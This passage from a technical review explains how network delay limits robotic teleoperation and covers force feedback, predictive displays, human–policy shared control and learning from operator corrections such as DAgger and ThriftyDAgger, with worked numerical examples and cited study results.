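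k therefore has to stay below about 3.1 per second at a delay of 0.5 seconds, and below 0.52 at 3 seconds. At 20 minutes the limit is 0.0013, so an error of 4 centimetres can be corrected by no more than about 3 millimetres a minute. In practice k has to be lower still, because overshooting begins when kL exceeds about 0.37.

According to Penin and Matsumoto, the instability arises when the total lag in a loop reaches half a cycle. A correction then arrives when the error has already reversed, so it pushes the wrong way and adds energy to the swing. In the brush example, the delay supplies only a quarter of a cycle. The other quarter arises because the operator sets the brush's speed, and its position always lags behind its speed.

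Khalil and Kwon (2026), in *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, produced the same kind of swinging in a simulated car. An automatic controller steered the car from delayed camera images at a target speed of 30 km/h. They did 30 runs for each amount of delay. The car finished every run with no added delay, 93% of runs with 75 milliseconds added to the video, 50% with 150 and 37% with 225. When they also delayed the commands by 100 milliseconds, only 10% of runs succeeded.

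Khalil and Kwon say performance collapsed between 150 and 225 milliseconds of added delay, but in their figures the biggest drop came earlier, between 75 and 150. The video was already delayed by about 62 milliseconds before they added any. Their controller kept the same settings throughout, whereas a human driver could steer more gently or slow down, so these numbers are not limits for people.

The limits for people are less precise. According to *Robotic teleoperation in hazardous environments*, drivers in controlled experiments swerved more, left their lane more often and reported a higher workload at a round-trip delay of about 300 milliseconds. The review cites one source that considers remote operation nearly infeasible above 700 milliseconds. But it also describes an unmanned ground vehicle whose operators still finished at delays close to 900 milliseconds, although they overcorrected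 severely and took longer. The delay a driver can tolerate depends on the speed and the road, so a single limit for all driving makes little sense.

Some widely quoted limits also rest on weak evidence. Provost and colleagues cite a finding that performance becomes unacceptable after 500 milliseconds, almost exactly the delay of their own car, but it comes from a study of multiplayer computer games. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports on a car whose steering could lag by up to 750 milliseconds, and judges it safe below 20 km/h. At that speed, the car can travel about 4 metres before the steering responds. The judgement is based on about 250 seconds of recorded driving, so the speed limit is more a sensible precaution than a measured threshold.

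### What force feedback costs

Force feedback adds another loop, because the returning force moves the operator's hand, which moves the robot. Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues (2016) point out in *Telerobotics* that against a stiff surface, a small movement can produce a large force. If that force returns late, it can throw the operator's hand back after the robot has moved away from the surface, and the robot may start to bounce.

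Engineers can prevent this by making the system passive, meaning it never gives out more energy than it has taken in or stored. The power flowing through the hand controller is its velocity times the force on it. Passive parts stay stable when connected, so engineers don't need an exact model of the steel or the operator's arm. An ordinary delayed link is not passive, because more energy can leave one end than entered the other.

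One remedy is to add damping, a resistance that grows with speed. Suppose software connects the hand controller to the robot with a virtual spring of stiffness K, and damps both ends by an amount B. For constant delays of τ₁ in one direction and τ₂ in the other, Niemeyer and colleagues give a condition that guarantees passivity:

B > K(τ₁ + τ₂)/2

If the damping B is 20 newton-seconds per metre and the delay is 0.05 seconds each way, the stiffness K can be almost 400 newtons per metre. An operator who pushes the hand controller one centimetre beyond the point of contact then feels at most 4 newtons. With a delay of 0.5 seconds each way, K can only be 40 and the same push meets at most 0.4 newtons, so steel feels like soft foam. Engineers could instead keep K near 400 by raising B to 200, but moving the hand at 10 centimetres a second would then take at least 20 newtons, even with the robot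 in open water.

Wave variables are a way of sending force and velocity so that a delay cannot create energy. For a velocity ẋ and a force F, the two sides exchange the combinations

u = (bẋ + F)/√(2b) and v = (bẋ − F)/√(2b)

The operator's side sends a wave u, and the robot's side returns a wave v. Expanding the squares gives ẋF = ½u² − ½v², where the first term is the power travelling towards the robot, the second is the power coming back, and neither can be negative. A wave that arrives late carries the same energy as one that arrives on time, so the link only stores energy during the delay, and the system stays passive however long the delay is.

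The operator still loses some of the feel. Raising the setting b strengthens the force feedback from contact but makes the robot feel heavier to move, so ideally the operator would lower b in open water and raise it just before touching the steel. Newer methods track the energy continuously and intervene only when the system is about to break the rule or has just broken it. They need less permanent damping and can also handle variable delays and lost packets.

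However, a stable system can still deliver old information. Wedler and colleagues say that current methods can give a faithful feel of contact only if the one-way delay is less than 0.1 seconds. From 2004 to 2010, the German robot arm ROKVISS on the International Space Station had a direct radio link to the ground with a delay of about 20 milliseconds, well within this limit, and its operators could feel what it touched. ROTEX, which flew on a space shuttle in 1993, had a round-trip delay of 6 to 7 seconds and no force feedback.

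Both robots orbited the Earth, so distance does not explain the difference. Penin and Matsumoto attribute delays of several seconds in orbit mainly to data processing at relay stations. A direct link avoids the relays, but Pennington notes that a single ground station can communicate with a spacecraft for only a fraction of each orbit. Mission planners must therefore choose between a short delay and a link that is available most of the time.

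Surgeons can work without force feedback. In 2001 a surgeon in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg by relying on vision alone. But the robot still has to touch the patient, and the kind of contact affects how much delay it can bear. In *Time Delay Investigation in Telerobotic Surgery*, Chai and Necsulescu (2021) simulated a surgical arm in contact with skin. Forces from sliding across the skin made little difference to the arm, but when it pressed straight in, it failed at shorter delays than they had expected. Because this was a simulation, the result does not provide a safe limit for surgery, but it is a reason to test each kind of contact separately.

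### Predictive displays

A computer can predict much of what an operator waits to see. If the operator tells an arm to move ten centimetres to the left, the computer can calculate where the arm will be and draw it there at once. Sheridan (1984) describes a display that overlays this drawing on the delayed video. The drawing shows where the real arm will be after the one-way delay, and where the video will show it after the round trip. If the operator stops for one round trip, the drawing and the video should coincide, so the operator can easily check the prediction.

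Sheridan reports that this display reduced completion times by "50-150 percent" at delays of 1 to 3 seconds. A time cannot fall by more than 100%, so the percentages are presumably relative to the shorter time, which would mean that tasks took 40% to 67% as long with the display as without it.

If the display's model of the scene is wrong, the robot may miss its target or press much too hard. If the model were perfect, engineers could program the whole task in advance and would not need an operator. Penin and Matsumoto call this the Roseborough Dilemma. They answer that a rough model is still useful if the robot can deal with the remaining error itself, for example by yielding slightly when it touches something. Contact is the hardest case because friction in a dusty place is difficult to predict. Wedler and colleagues warn that even tiny errors in the model can quickly overload the robot.

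More recent displays alter the video itself. *Robotic teleoperation in hazardous environments* describes a display that shifts the delayed picture to match the vehicle's predicted position, which cut completion times by up to 26%. Others use learned models to generate the missing frames at network delays of 250 to 500 milliseconds. These methods work best for the robot's own movements. For example, a remote driver's display can predict where the car will be in half a second, but not whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb.

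ROTEX extended prediction to whole tasks. Its operators could test and adjust a task in a simulation that had no delay, then send that task to the robot. The robot carried it out using its own sensors, so the operator no longer had to guide each movement.

### Why coarser commands bear more delay

Wedler and colleagues conclude that as the delay increases, it becomes more efficient to make the robot as autonomous as possible, although every operation still needs some human control. Penin and Matsumoto's survey similarly matches force feedback to short delays, predictive displays to delays of several seconds, and supervisory control to delays of several minutes. Together with the experiments, these sources give a rough range for each mode. The first three rows are based on measurements, while the last three are estimates based largely on practice in space.

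| Way of controlling | Round-trip delay it can bear | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Haptic telepresence | About 0.2 seconds | A faithful feel of contact |
| Telemanipulation and teledriving, with continuous correction | About 0.3 seconds for driving, 0.25 to 1.5 seconds for work with an arm | Overshooting by the operator |
| Telemanipulation with waiting or a predictive display | Several seconds | A scene that stays still or is easy to model |
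| Scripted control | Seconds in a changing scene, up to a day in a still one | Events that the script does not cover |
| Supervisory control | Minutes to a day | Whether the robot can finish the task alone |
| Autonomous decision-making and mission adaptation | Hours to days | How long the goals remain valid |

Coarser commands help because the fast feedback loop no longer runs through the operator. Each loop has to meet the condition kL < π/2 only for its own delay. If the inspection robot measures its distance from the steel and corrects it on board within 10 milliseconds, k can be as high as 157 per second, however far away the operator is. Robots in space already make some urgent decisions on board, such as how hard to press on something or how to avoid a hazard. *Space teleoperation through time delay* (Sheridan, 1993) describes arrangements ranging from an arm that starts controlling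 its own force when it touches something to the automation of larger parts of a job.

Coarser commands also reduce the number of waits. If the operator sends the ten 3-second movements as one task at a delay of 20 minutes, N falls from 10 to 1, and the job takes 20 and a half minutes instead of 3 hours and 20 minutes. A learned policy can let the operator do the same with movements that are hard to script, but the operator has to trust it for longer, since a mistake may continue for at least 20 minutes before any command can stop it.

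Shared control falls between these cases. Niemeyer and colleagues describe an operator who sends only the rough path over a slow link while the robot makes fine adjustments using its own sensors. The operator's commands still arrive late, so they must be limited to the parts of the steering that change slowly.

Corrective intervention is sensitive to delay even though it is rare, because an operator who takes over controls the robot directly. At a delay of 3 seconds, a brush that slips off the weld keeps moving for at least 3 seconds before the correction reaches it, unless the robot notices the problem and stops to ask for help. The delay also affects what the robot learns. Because the operator is responding to an old image, the training software has to pair the command with that image instead of the newest one.

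The Moon is close enough for some direct control. Penin and Matsumoto put the round trip at about 3 seconds, and Black gives 5 to 6 seconds for a link through a relay satellite. A rover moving at 3 km/h covers 2.5 metres in 3 seconds, the same distance as the car travelling at 36 km/h with a quarter-second delay. Operators can therefore drive slowly, or move a short way and wait to see the result. *Towards Supervising Remote Dexterous Robots Across Time Delay* argues that sending a whole day's plan to a robot on the Moon would be excessive. It proposes software that uses the operator's movements in a virtual control room to predict what they are trying to do.

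Operators of robots on Mars send a day's commands at once and look at the results before preparing the next batch. The signal takes minutes, and operators also have a limited number of opportunities to send commands. If they have one opportunity a day, the delay L in Ferrell's estimate is effectively a day, and ten separate movements with a check after each take ten days.

Underwater, the delay depends on whether the robot has a cable. Signals in a cable travel so fast that the delay comes almost entirely from the equipment. With an acoustic link, the round-trip delay to a robot 4 kilometres away is more than 5 seconds, about the same as to a robot on the Moon with a relay. At 150 metres the round trip takes only 0.2 seconds, which would be short enough for steering. But acoustic links usually carry far too little data for good live video, so the operator of an inspection robot without a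 cable may have to send it tasks instead of steering it, even when it is close by.

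## How can a person and a learned policy steer at the same time?

When an operator and a policy share control, the software has to infer what the operator wants and decide how much the policy should contribute. The simplest way to combine their commands is a weighted average:

u = (1 − α)u_h + αu_r

Here u_h is the operator's command, u_r is the policy's, and u is the command the robot carries out. The weight α runs from 0 (direct control) to 1 (no operator influence). Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) call this policy blending in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* and treat several older forms of assistance as versions of it.

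Shared control is older than learned policies. In *Shared Control/Autonomy*, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026) trace the term to work on space robots at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s. Of the 195 papers they reviewed from 2020 to 2024, 32 used blending. Only optimisation was more common, with 41 papers.

### Inferring the goal

Suppose an operator is steering a robot arm towards one of two cups. The robot can see both cups but doesn't know which one the operator wants. It could simply assume the nearest, but the path so far often provides better evidence. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, measure how far the path departs from an efficient route to each goal. In its simplified form, their rule is

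P(G | path) ∝ P(G) · exp(−[C(S→U) + C(U→G) − C(S→G)])

P(G) is the probability of goal G before the movement begins, S is the starting point and U is the current position. C is the cost of a path, such as its length. The robot assumes the lowest-cost path for the parts it has not observed. The bracketed expression is therefore the extra cost of going to G through U.

For example, suppose the gripper has travelled 20 centimetres in a straight line. Cup A was 25 centimetres from the start and is now 15 away, so reaching it by this route means a detour of 10 centimetres. Cup B was 48 centimetres from the start and is now 30 away, a detour of only 2. If both cups were equally likely at first and each 5 centimetres of detour divides a cup's likelihood by e, the probability that cup B is the goal is e^(−0.4)/(e^(−0.4) + e^(−2)), or about 83%, although cup A is much nearer.

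Dragan and Srinivasa tested both methods on recordings of eight people who moved a robot arm with their own bodies. The path-based method identified the correct object for more of each movement. The target was always the farther of two objects, which disadvantaged the nearest-object method, but the path-based method still did better when they allowed for this. However, if one object is behind another, a slight deviation makes the path-based method favour the farther one. The method also relies on people taking efficient routes, and some participants moved one joint at a time.

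### Deciding how much to help

Dragan and Srinivasa propose that α should depend on how confident the robot is in its prediction. One simple measure of confidence is

c = max(0, 1 − d/D)

where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is a distance beyond which confidence is zero.

This can go wrong when the gripper happens to start near the wrong cup. Suppose D is 40 centimetres, α equals c, and the gripper is 12 centimetres from the left cup, so α is 0.7. The operator wants the cup on the right and moves towards it at 0.4 metres a second. The policy moves left at 0.2 metres a second. Counting movement to the right as positive, the result is

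u = 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.2 = −0.02 metres a second

The arm drifts towards the wrong cup at only 2 centimetres a second, although the operator's command is twice as fast as the policy's. This drift also raises the robot's confidence. When the gripper is 10 centimetres from the left cup, α is 0.75 and the arm moves left at 5 centimetres a second.

With α at two thirds, the arm in this example would stop. In general, it stops if the policy's command points exactly opposite to the operator's, is k times as fast, and α = 1/(k + 1). Dragan and Srinivasa prove that the operator can always find a command that gets the arm moving again, unless the policy and α change to cancel every possible command. Pushing right at 0.6 metres a second would work here if α stayed at 0.7. However, the proof does not guarantee that the arm will reach the right cup.

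They also tested how forcefully a robot should help. In the timid mode, α rose with confidence but stopped short of full control, while in the aggressive mode, the robot took over once its confidence passed a threshold. Tasks averaged about 28 seconds, and they took 30.1 seconds longer when the robot had the wrong goal than when it had the right one. Aggressive help was faster for every participant when the task was hard and the robot had the right goal, but it did badly when the goal was wrong.

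The aggressive mode was 19.4 seconds slower on average, but this average means little because the robot was wrong by design in half the tasks. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that aggressive help saves time if the robot is wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. That estimate comes from eight people and two objects on a table, so it is at most a rough guide for other robots.

As with conflicting demonstrations, averaging two sensible commands can fail. If the operator steers left around a pillar and the policy steers right, the robot may hit it. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) proved that linear blending is suboptimal for safety, efficiency and agreement with the user. Trautman's alternative, which includes linear blending as a special case, treats the commands as evidence about the whole route.

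Human and robot input can also be combined at a higher level than motor commands. The wheelchair in *Goal Blending for Responsive Shared Autonomy in a Navigating Vehicle* blends the two when it chooses the next nearby point to drive to. The aim is to keep the chair responsive in cluttered places, where many systems effectively take control away from the user at critical moments.

### Helping before the goal is clear

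A robot can help without settling on one goal. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, had the robot keep a probability for every goal and choose the action with the lowest expected cost:

Q(b, a, u) = Σ b(g) Q_g(x, a, u)

The sum runs over all goals g. The probability of each goal is b(g), and Q_g is the estimated cost of taking action a from position x and then continuing to that goal. The cost includes a penalty for departing from the operator's command, u.

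Suppose both cups are 30 centimetres ahead, one slightly to the left and the other slightly to the right. A robot that waits until it is confident which cup the operator wants gives no help at first. With this method, the robot moves forward immediately because that brings it closer to both cups, and the operator only has to indicate left or right. If the gripper is midway between the cups, no movement brings it closer to both, so the robot leaves the steering to the operator until the goal becomes clearer.

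Finding the best action under uncertainty is usually too hard to compute, so hindsight optimisation simplifies the problem by assuming that the robot will know the goal after the next step. The robot therefore never moves just to test what the operator wants. Javdani and colleagues infer the goal only from the operator's commands, not from the resulting movement, so the arm's drift in the earlier example would not count as evidence for the left cup.

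In an experiment comparing hindsight optimisation with blending, ten people used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were significantly faster and gave significantly less input with hindsight optimisation. Javdani (2017) later tested the method in a feeding task with 23 recruited participants. The predictor used for blending could not confidently predict the goal 69% of the time, so a method that waits for a confident prediction has little opportunity to help.

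### Learned help without a list of goals

Both methods need a list of possible goals, which is awkward for a drone that could land anywhere. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) describes an assistant trained without one. This "copilot" receives the pilot's command and its own sensor readings, and learns by trial and error how well each action tends to turn out. Part of its reward is the same for all users, such as a penalty for flying too fast. The rest depends on whether the attempt succeeded, which the user can indicate by pressing a button. The copilot can therefore learn how a pilot's commands relate to a goal it cannot observe.

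The copilot scores every action, with the worst at zero, and accepts those that score at least (1 − τ) times as much as the best. It then carries out the accepted action closest to the pilot's command. A higher τ lets worse commands through. If the best action scores 10 and τ is 0.6, the cutoff is 4, so a command that scores 5 goes through unchanged, while the copilot replaces one that scores 2. A pilot who is flying reasonably well therefore keeps full control, whereas blending with a fixed α would still average in the copilot's command.

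Reddy and colleagues tested the copilot with 12 people in a game where the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. Only the player could see the flags. Every participant landed successfully more often and crashed less often with the copilot than without it. The human-copilot pairs also landed successfully more often than the copilot alone, but they crashed more often. Participants found the copilot somewhat inconsistent and too quick to steady the craft.

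Four people also used a copilot to fly a real quadrotor, a small four-rotor drone. The pilot had to aim the drone's camera at an object while the copilot focused on landing. The results were again good, but Reddy and colleagues call this evidence mainly anecdotal. The copilot also followed the pilot's commands exactly while the pilot pressed a key and flew by itself otherwise, so the two took turns steering.

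*Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* (2022) provides a larger test. Its assistant sensed its surroundings with two depth cameras and was not given the pilot's choice among nine landing platforms. In a study with 28 people, successful landings rose from 51.4% without help to 98.2% with it, and participants reported a lower workload.

### Diffusion and vision-language-action models

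Newer types of policy can change both steps of shared control. With a diffusion policy, for example, the software can start from the operator's command with some noise added, instead of from random numbers, and let the policy refine it. A little noise leaves the command nearly intact, while a lot lets the policy replace it, so the amount of noise has a similar effect to α. The result should resemble a demonstrated movement, so the policy is unlikely to choose the average that hits the pillar. But the policy may also "correct" an unusual movement that the operator intended.

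A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into movements. If the operator says "the red cup", the robot has much less to guess, and the operator can use the joystick for the rest. However, Javdani points out that many goals vary continuously, such as where to put an object down or how large a bite of food to cut. People can't specify these precisely in advance, so the robot still has to infer part of the goal from their movements.

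There is less evidence for these methods than for blending. Among the 195 papers they reviewed, Hagenow and colleagues found only ten that used generative models and three that used large language models, but their count stops at 2024. The language models mostly specified tasks or inferred what the user wanted. Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Shared Autonomy*, mention a 2025 system that uses a language model to switch a joystick between control modes, such as moving the gripper and turning it. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), which presents a method for navigation, still divides shared control into estimating intent, planning and blending. A more capable model can improve each part, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give the operator's command.

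### Effects on workload and trust

*Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust in Teleoperated Trajectory Tracking* (Pan, Eden and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on how the blending weight affects operators. The researchers asked 24 people to use a small hand controller to make a robot arm in the next room follow a moving point along a wavy line for ten seconds. Participants saw a virtual image of the robot on a screen. While steering, they also had to tap a rhythm from memory on a keyboard, which tested their spare attention.

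The researchers set α to 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 in different rounds of five trials. They analysed only the rounds at 0.2 and 0.8, so that people had time to get used to low or high autonomy first. The average tracking error was 2.16 centimetres at 0.2 and 0.83 centimetres at 0.8. When the robot helped more, participants reported a lower workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire and more trust in the robot's reliability and ability.

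The other measures of workload did not confirm the questionnaire results. Tapping errors were slightly smaller with more help, but the difference was not statistically significant, and participants' pupil size showed no clear effect. Pan and colleagues note that the measures cover different lengths of time and may capture different aspects of workload. People may also have felt less burdened simply because the task was going well.

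Pan and colleagues expected the relationship between workload and trust to depend on the robot's autonomy, but found no clear interaction (p = 0.34). There was only a visible trend in which people who reported a higher workload seemed to trust the robot less at high autonomy, while at low autonomy trust stayed about the same whatever their workload. A study of 24 people at two levels of autonomy could easily miss a modest interaction, so the result does not prove that workload and trust are independent.

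The robot also had an unusual advantage, because it knew the exact path and followed it accurately. Trust might not have risen if the robot had sometimes steered towards the wrong place. The connection between operator and robot was also fast, so the study doesn't show whether blending helps as much when the operator sees the result after a delay.

In a second study, *Using Fitts' Law to Benchmark Assisted Human-Robot Performance* (2024), the same team had 24 people move the arm between targets of different sizes and distances. They described the time per movement, in seconds, with the equation

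MT = −0.28 + 0.54·ID − 0.08α − 0.18α·ID

The index of difficulty (ID) rises when the target is smaller or farther away. Raising α from 0 to 0.8 cuts the predicted time from 2.2 to 1.5 seconds for the hardest movements (ID 4.62) and from 1.2 to 0.8 seconds for the easiest (ID 2.79). Participants again reported less workload and more trust with more help, but at high autonomy they tended to trust the robot less when the targets were harder.

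Help that comes and goes may be more demanding. Liang, Tian and colleagues had 30 people control two robot arms in tasks such as putting test tubes in a rack. Ten had no help, and ten had help triggered by a fixed geometric rule. For the other ten, software estimated the operator's emotions from face video, heart signals and arm movements, and offered help after a full second of apparent stress, frustration, fatigue or sadness. The robot then took full control of one arm while the operator kept controlling the other, so their commands were not blended within either arm.

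Participants later reviewed the recordings and labelled their own emotions. "Productive" states, meaning focused or happy, made up 56.7% of labels without help, 71.4% with the fixed rule and 79.2% with the emotion-based rule. Negative states made up 13.4%, 9.0% and 11.0%. In the first task, though, both groups that received help reported a higher mental workload than the group without it. Liang, Tian and colleagues attribute this to the effort of getting used to the interventions. Some participants concentrated so hard on the camera view that they missed the messages announcing help, and then struggled briefly with the robot for control.

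It is doubtful that reading emotions caused the improvement. The software identified the correct emotion only 26% of the time, although it beat the other programs in the comparison. Satisfaction was also slightly lower than with the fixed rule. Each group of ten contained different people, so differences between the groups may partly reflect who was in them.

### When operators feel they have lost control

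People do not always prefer the help that makes them faster. In the 2015 experiment by Javdani and colleagues, participants recognised that they worked more quickly with hindsight optimisation, but felt more in control with blending. They rated how much they would like to use each system, giving blending 4.9 out of 7 and hindsight optimisation 4.1. Most also leaned towards blending when they had to choose, but neither difference was statistically significant. One participant disliked the feeling that the robot had a mind of its own, despite working faster with it.

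People also used the help differently. Some who liked hindsight optimisation let the robot do most of the task and gave only small corrections. Those who preferred blending often gave commands that opposed the robot's movements, which suggests it was taking a route they would not have chosen. Several participants thought they might like the method more with practice. An explanation of how it worked, which they did not receive, might also have helped.

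In the later feeding study, people again felt less in control as the robot's autonomy increased, but they ranked hindsight optimisation above blending. People therefore don't always reject help that reduces their control. Their preference may depend on how hard the task is. Dragan and Srinivasa found that people preferred aggressive help on hard tasks when the robot was right, but were divided on easy ones. Some chose timid help even when it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control.

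People can also be mistaken about how much control they have. Some of Dragan and Srinivasa's participants followed the robot's movement without realising it had taken over, because it was doing what they had intended. In the study of two-armed control, people rated their overall control at 5.8 out of 10 without help, 6.5 with the fixed rule and 7.4 with the emotion-based rule, even though the robot sometimes took over one of the arms. They may have been rating how well the task went more than how much they were steering.

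### What a robot can learn from a shared movement

A recording of shared control is harder to learn from than a recording of direct control, because the movement is only partly the operator's. In the example with the two cups, the arm drifted left at 2 centimetres a second. A learning algorithm that had only this movement could conclude that the operator wanted the left cup. If the robot also recorded α and the policy's command, the operator's command can be recovered:

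u_h = (u − αu_r)/(1 − α)

This gives (−0.02 + 0.14)/0.3, or 0.4 metres a second to the right. But dividing by 0.3 more than triples any measurement error in u, and when α is 1 the command cannot be recovered. Recording the operator's command directly is much better.

A policy trained to copy the combined movement learns partly from its own commands. Suppose the operator always gives the same command in a certain situation and α is 0.7. A policy that perfectly copies the combined movement goes only 30% of the way from its old command to the operator's. Repeating the process with each new policy leaves 17% of the original difference after five rounds.

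Training the policy on the operator's command instead of the combined movement does not completely solve the problem, because people adapt to the help. If the operator wants the arm to move right at 0.1 metres a second while the policy pulls left at 0.2, the operator has to command (0.1 + 0.7 × 0.2)/0.3, or 0.8 metres a second. A policy that copied this command would move eight times too fast. Here, unlike in the earlier example, the combined movement is the better record of what the operator wanted.

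A missing command is also ambiguous. One of Javdani and colleagues' participants never steered along one axis because the robot was already moving the right way. Pan and colleagues found that people moved faster as the robot's share increased, which brought them closer to its speed. The tracking errors in their first study also suggest that people steer less carefully when they have more help. If the robot had carried out the combined command perfectly, the operators' commands would have been off by about 2.7 centimetres at α = 0.2 and 4.2 centimetres at α = 0.8. The robot's tracking error may explain part of this difference, but Dragan and Srinivasa also observed less precise steering under aggressive help, which made the operator's goal harder to predict.

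Javdani and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people ignore the robot's help when they choose their commands. A better model would estimate what the operator expected the robot to do, but that expectation is also hidden and changes with practice. Recording some movements with α at 0 avoids the problem, since the robot then does exactly what the operator commands.

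## How does a robot learn from a person who steps in to correct it?

In a corrective intervention, the operator steers alone for a while, so the recording is as clear as one of direct control. It also includes examples of how to recover from the robot's own mistakes, which ordinary demonstrations usually lack.

### Why a copied policy drifts

Suppose engineers use behaviour cloning to train the underwater inspection robot on recordings of skilled operators brushing welds. These operators rarely let the brush stray by more than a centimetre, so the recordings contain hardly any images of a brush three centimetres off. When the policy works alone, a small error moves the brush slightly to one side. The camera image then differs a little from those in the recordings, so the next action is more likely to be wrong and may move the brush further away. Researchers call this compounding error.

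Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on how bad it can get. Let T be the number of steps in the task. Let ε be the error rate, the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert in the situations that the expert visits. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the total expected cost J of the learned policy π satisfies

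J(π) ≤ J(π_h) + T²ε

where π_h is the human expert's way of acting. T appears squared because the first error can happen at any of the T steps, and in the worst case every step after it also goes wrong.

A policy that acts ten times a second in a one-minute task has T = 600. If it makes one error in 10,000 actions, the resulting loss can equal up to 36 completely failed steps. Doubling the task to two minutes quadruples that limit to 144. Many policies do better because they happen to drift back, but Ross and colleagues point to problems where the loss does grow with the square of T. More demonstrations can reduce the error rate ε, but the loss can still grow with the square of T.

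### DAgger step by step

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It collects the expert's advice in the situations that the learned policy actually gets into:

1. An expert demonstrates the task, and engineers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. The robot runs this policy, mistakes included, and records the situations it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of these situations with the action they would have taken.
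4. The engineers add the new labels to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in a test.

If the brush is three centimetres to the left of the weld, the expert's label is a movement to the right, even if the robot went further left. Training on the whole collection in step 4 also helps prevent the forgetting that online learning can cause. In early rounds, a poor policy may lead the robot into situations that a better one would never reach. The algorithm can therefore carry out the expert's action with probability β and the policy's action otherwise, reducing β from round to round.

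Under suitable conditions, the best policy from this process satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π_h) + uTε + c

Here ε is the error rate in the situations the learned policies visit, and c is a constant that does not grow with T. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a bad brush stroke takes at most five steps to repair, u is 5. With the same ε as before, the middle term only doubles, from 0.3 for the one-minute task to 0.6 for the two-minute task. Keeping ε that low is harder, though, because the policy now has to handle a wider range of situations.

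The improvement also depends on whether the expert can repair the robot's mistakes. If the robot drops a glass, no expert can undo the damage, and u may be as large as T, in which case the error bound again grows with the square of T. The number of rounds that the theorem requires grows roughly in proportion to uT, which is 3,000 in this example, while experiments with real robots often use fewer than ten rounds. The theory explains why it helps to collect data on a policy's own mistakes, but it does not guarantee a success rate for any particular robot.

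### Who decides when to correct

The original DAgger is awkward for human experts because they have to give commands without being fully in control. If β is 0, a driver turns a steering wheel that has no effect on the car. If β is between 0 and 1, the car follows the driver's commands only at randomly chosen time steps. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that drivers experience this as lag in the controls and change how they steer, which degrades the labels.

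In their method, human-gated DAgger, the person decides when to take over. The robot carries out

a = g·a_h + (1 − g)·a_r

where a_h is the person's action and a_r the policy's. This resembles the blending formula of shared control, but g can only be 1 or 0, and the person sets it. The computer adds actions to the training data only while g is 1.

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a car that had to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. Every policy started from 10,000 labelled actions and then had five more rounds of training, each with about 2,000 new labels. In simulation, learning was faster and more stable with HG-DAgger than with DAgger or behaviour cloning, judged by how often the car left the road or hit something. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the driver controlled the car only about half the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the lag the driver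 felt caused this instability. They also ran tests with a real car and simulated obstacles. The driver took over by turning the wheel and pressed a button to hand control back.

HG-DAgger requires the person to watch constantly. Kelly and colleagues consider it unsuitable where people can't recognise danger and react quickly, which rules out many robots controlled over slow links.

The robot can also ask for help itself. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, have it do so when a situation is either new or risky. To measure novelty, they train several policies on different samples of the data and compare the actions that these policies propose. If the proposals differ widely, the data probably doesn't cover the situation well. Risk is

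Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

where Q is a learned estimate of the chance of success if the robot takes action a in situation s and then continues with its own policy. The two tests catch different problems. For example, the robot may have seen a narrow gap between two pipes many times and still be likely to get stuck in it.

The operator sets how often the robot may ask for help, such as in 1% of steps. The software then sets one threshold for novelty and one for risk, each at a level that only 1% of past situations would have exceeded. Control returns to the robot once its proposed action is close to the operator's and the risk is below the median. This stricter condition makes corrections longer and reduces switching between the robot and the operator.

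Hoque and colleagues compared several methods on a simulated task in which a robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger are earlier methods in which the robot asks for help when it predicts that its action would differ too much from the person's.

| Method | Who starts a correction | Corrections per attempt | Human actions per attempt | Success alone after training |
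|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Nobody | None | None | 24 of 100 |
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24 of 100 |
| LazyDAgger | Robot | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48 of 100 |
| HG-DAgger | Person | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 of 100 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 of 100 |

ThriftyDAgger produced the best policy but required the most human actions. Without either the novelty test or the risk test, its success rate fell to 49%. With a real surgical robot routing a cable around pegs, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10, a difference too small to rank them.

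Whether ThriftyDAgger is less work depends on what an interruption costs. Hoque and colleagues define the burden on the operator as

B = C(L + I)

where C is the number of switches to human control, I is the number of actions in each correction, and L is the cost of a switch, expressed in actions. From the table, the burden per attempt is about 0.88L + 43.6 for ThriftyDAgger and 1.49L + 20.3 for HG-DAgger. ThriftyDAgger therefore comes out ahead only if a switch costs more than about 38 actions. That is plausible for somebody who has to stop writing a report, but less so for somebody who is already holding the controls.

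However, the formula leaves out the time spent watching, which is the main burden of HG-DAgger. In a second experiment, ten people each looked after three simulated robots. With ThriftyDAgger, they could play a card-matching game between requests for help. They found 33 pairs on average, and the robots completed 9.2 tasks. With HG-DAgger, they had to watch all three robots and could not play, yet the robots completed only 5.1 tasks. Participants also reported more mental load and frustration with HG-DAgger. The difference would probably be smaller with a single robot, which is easier to watch.

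Letting the robot decide when to ask for help reduces the person's workload but requires the person to trust the robot more. ThriftyDAgger's two tests are a simple form of competence analysis, and a robot that misjudges its own competence may carry on when it should ask for help.
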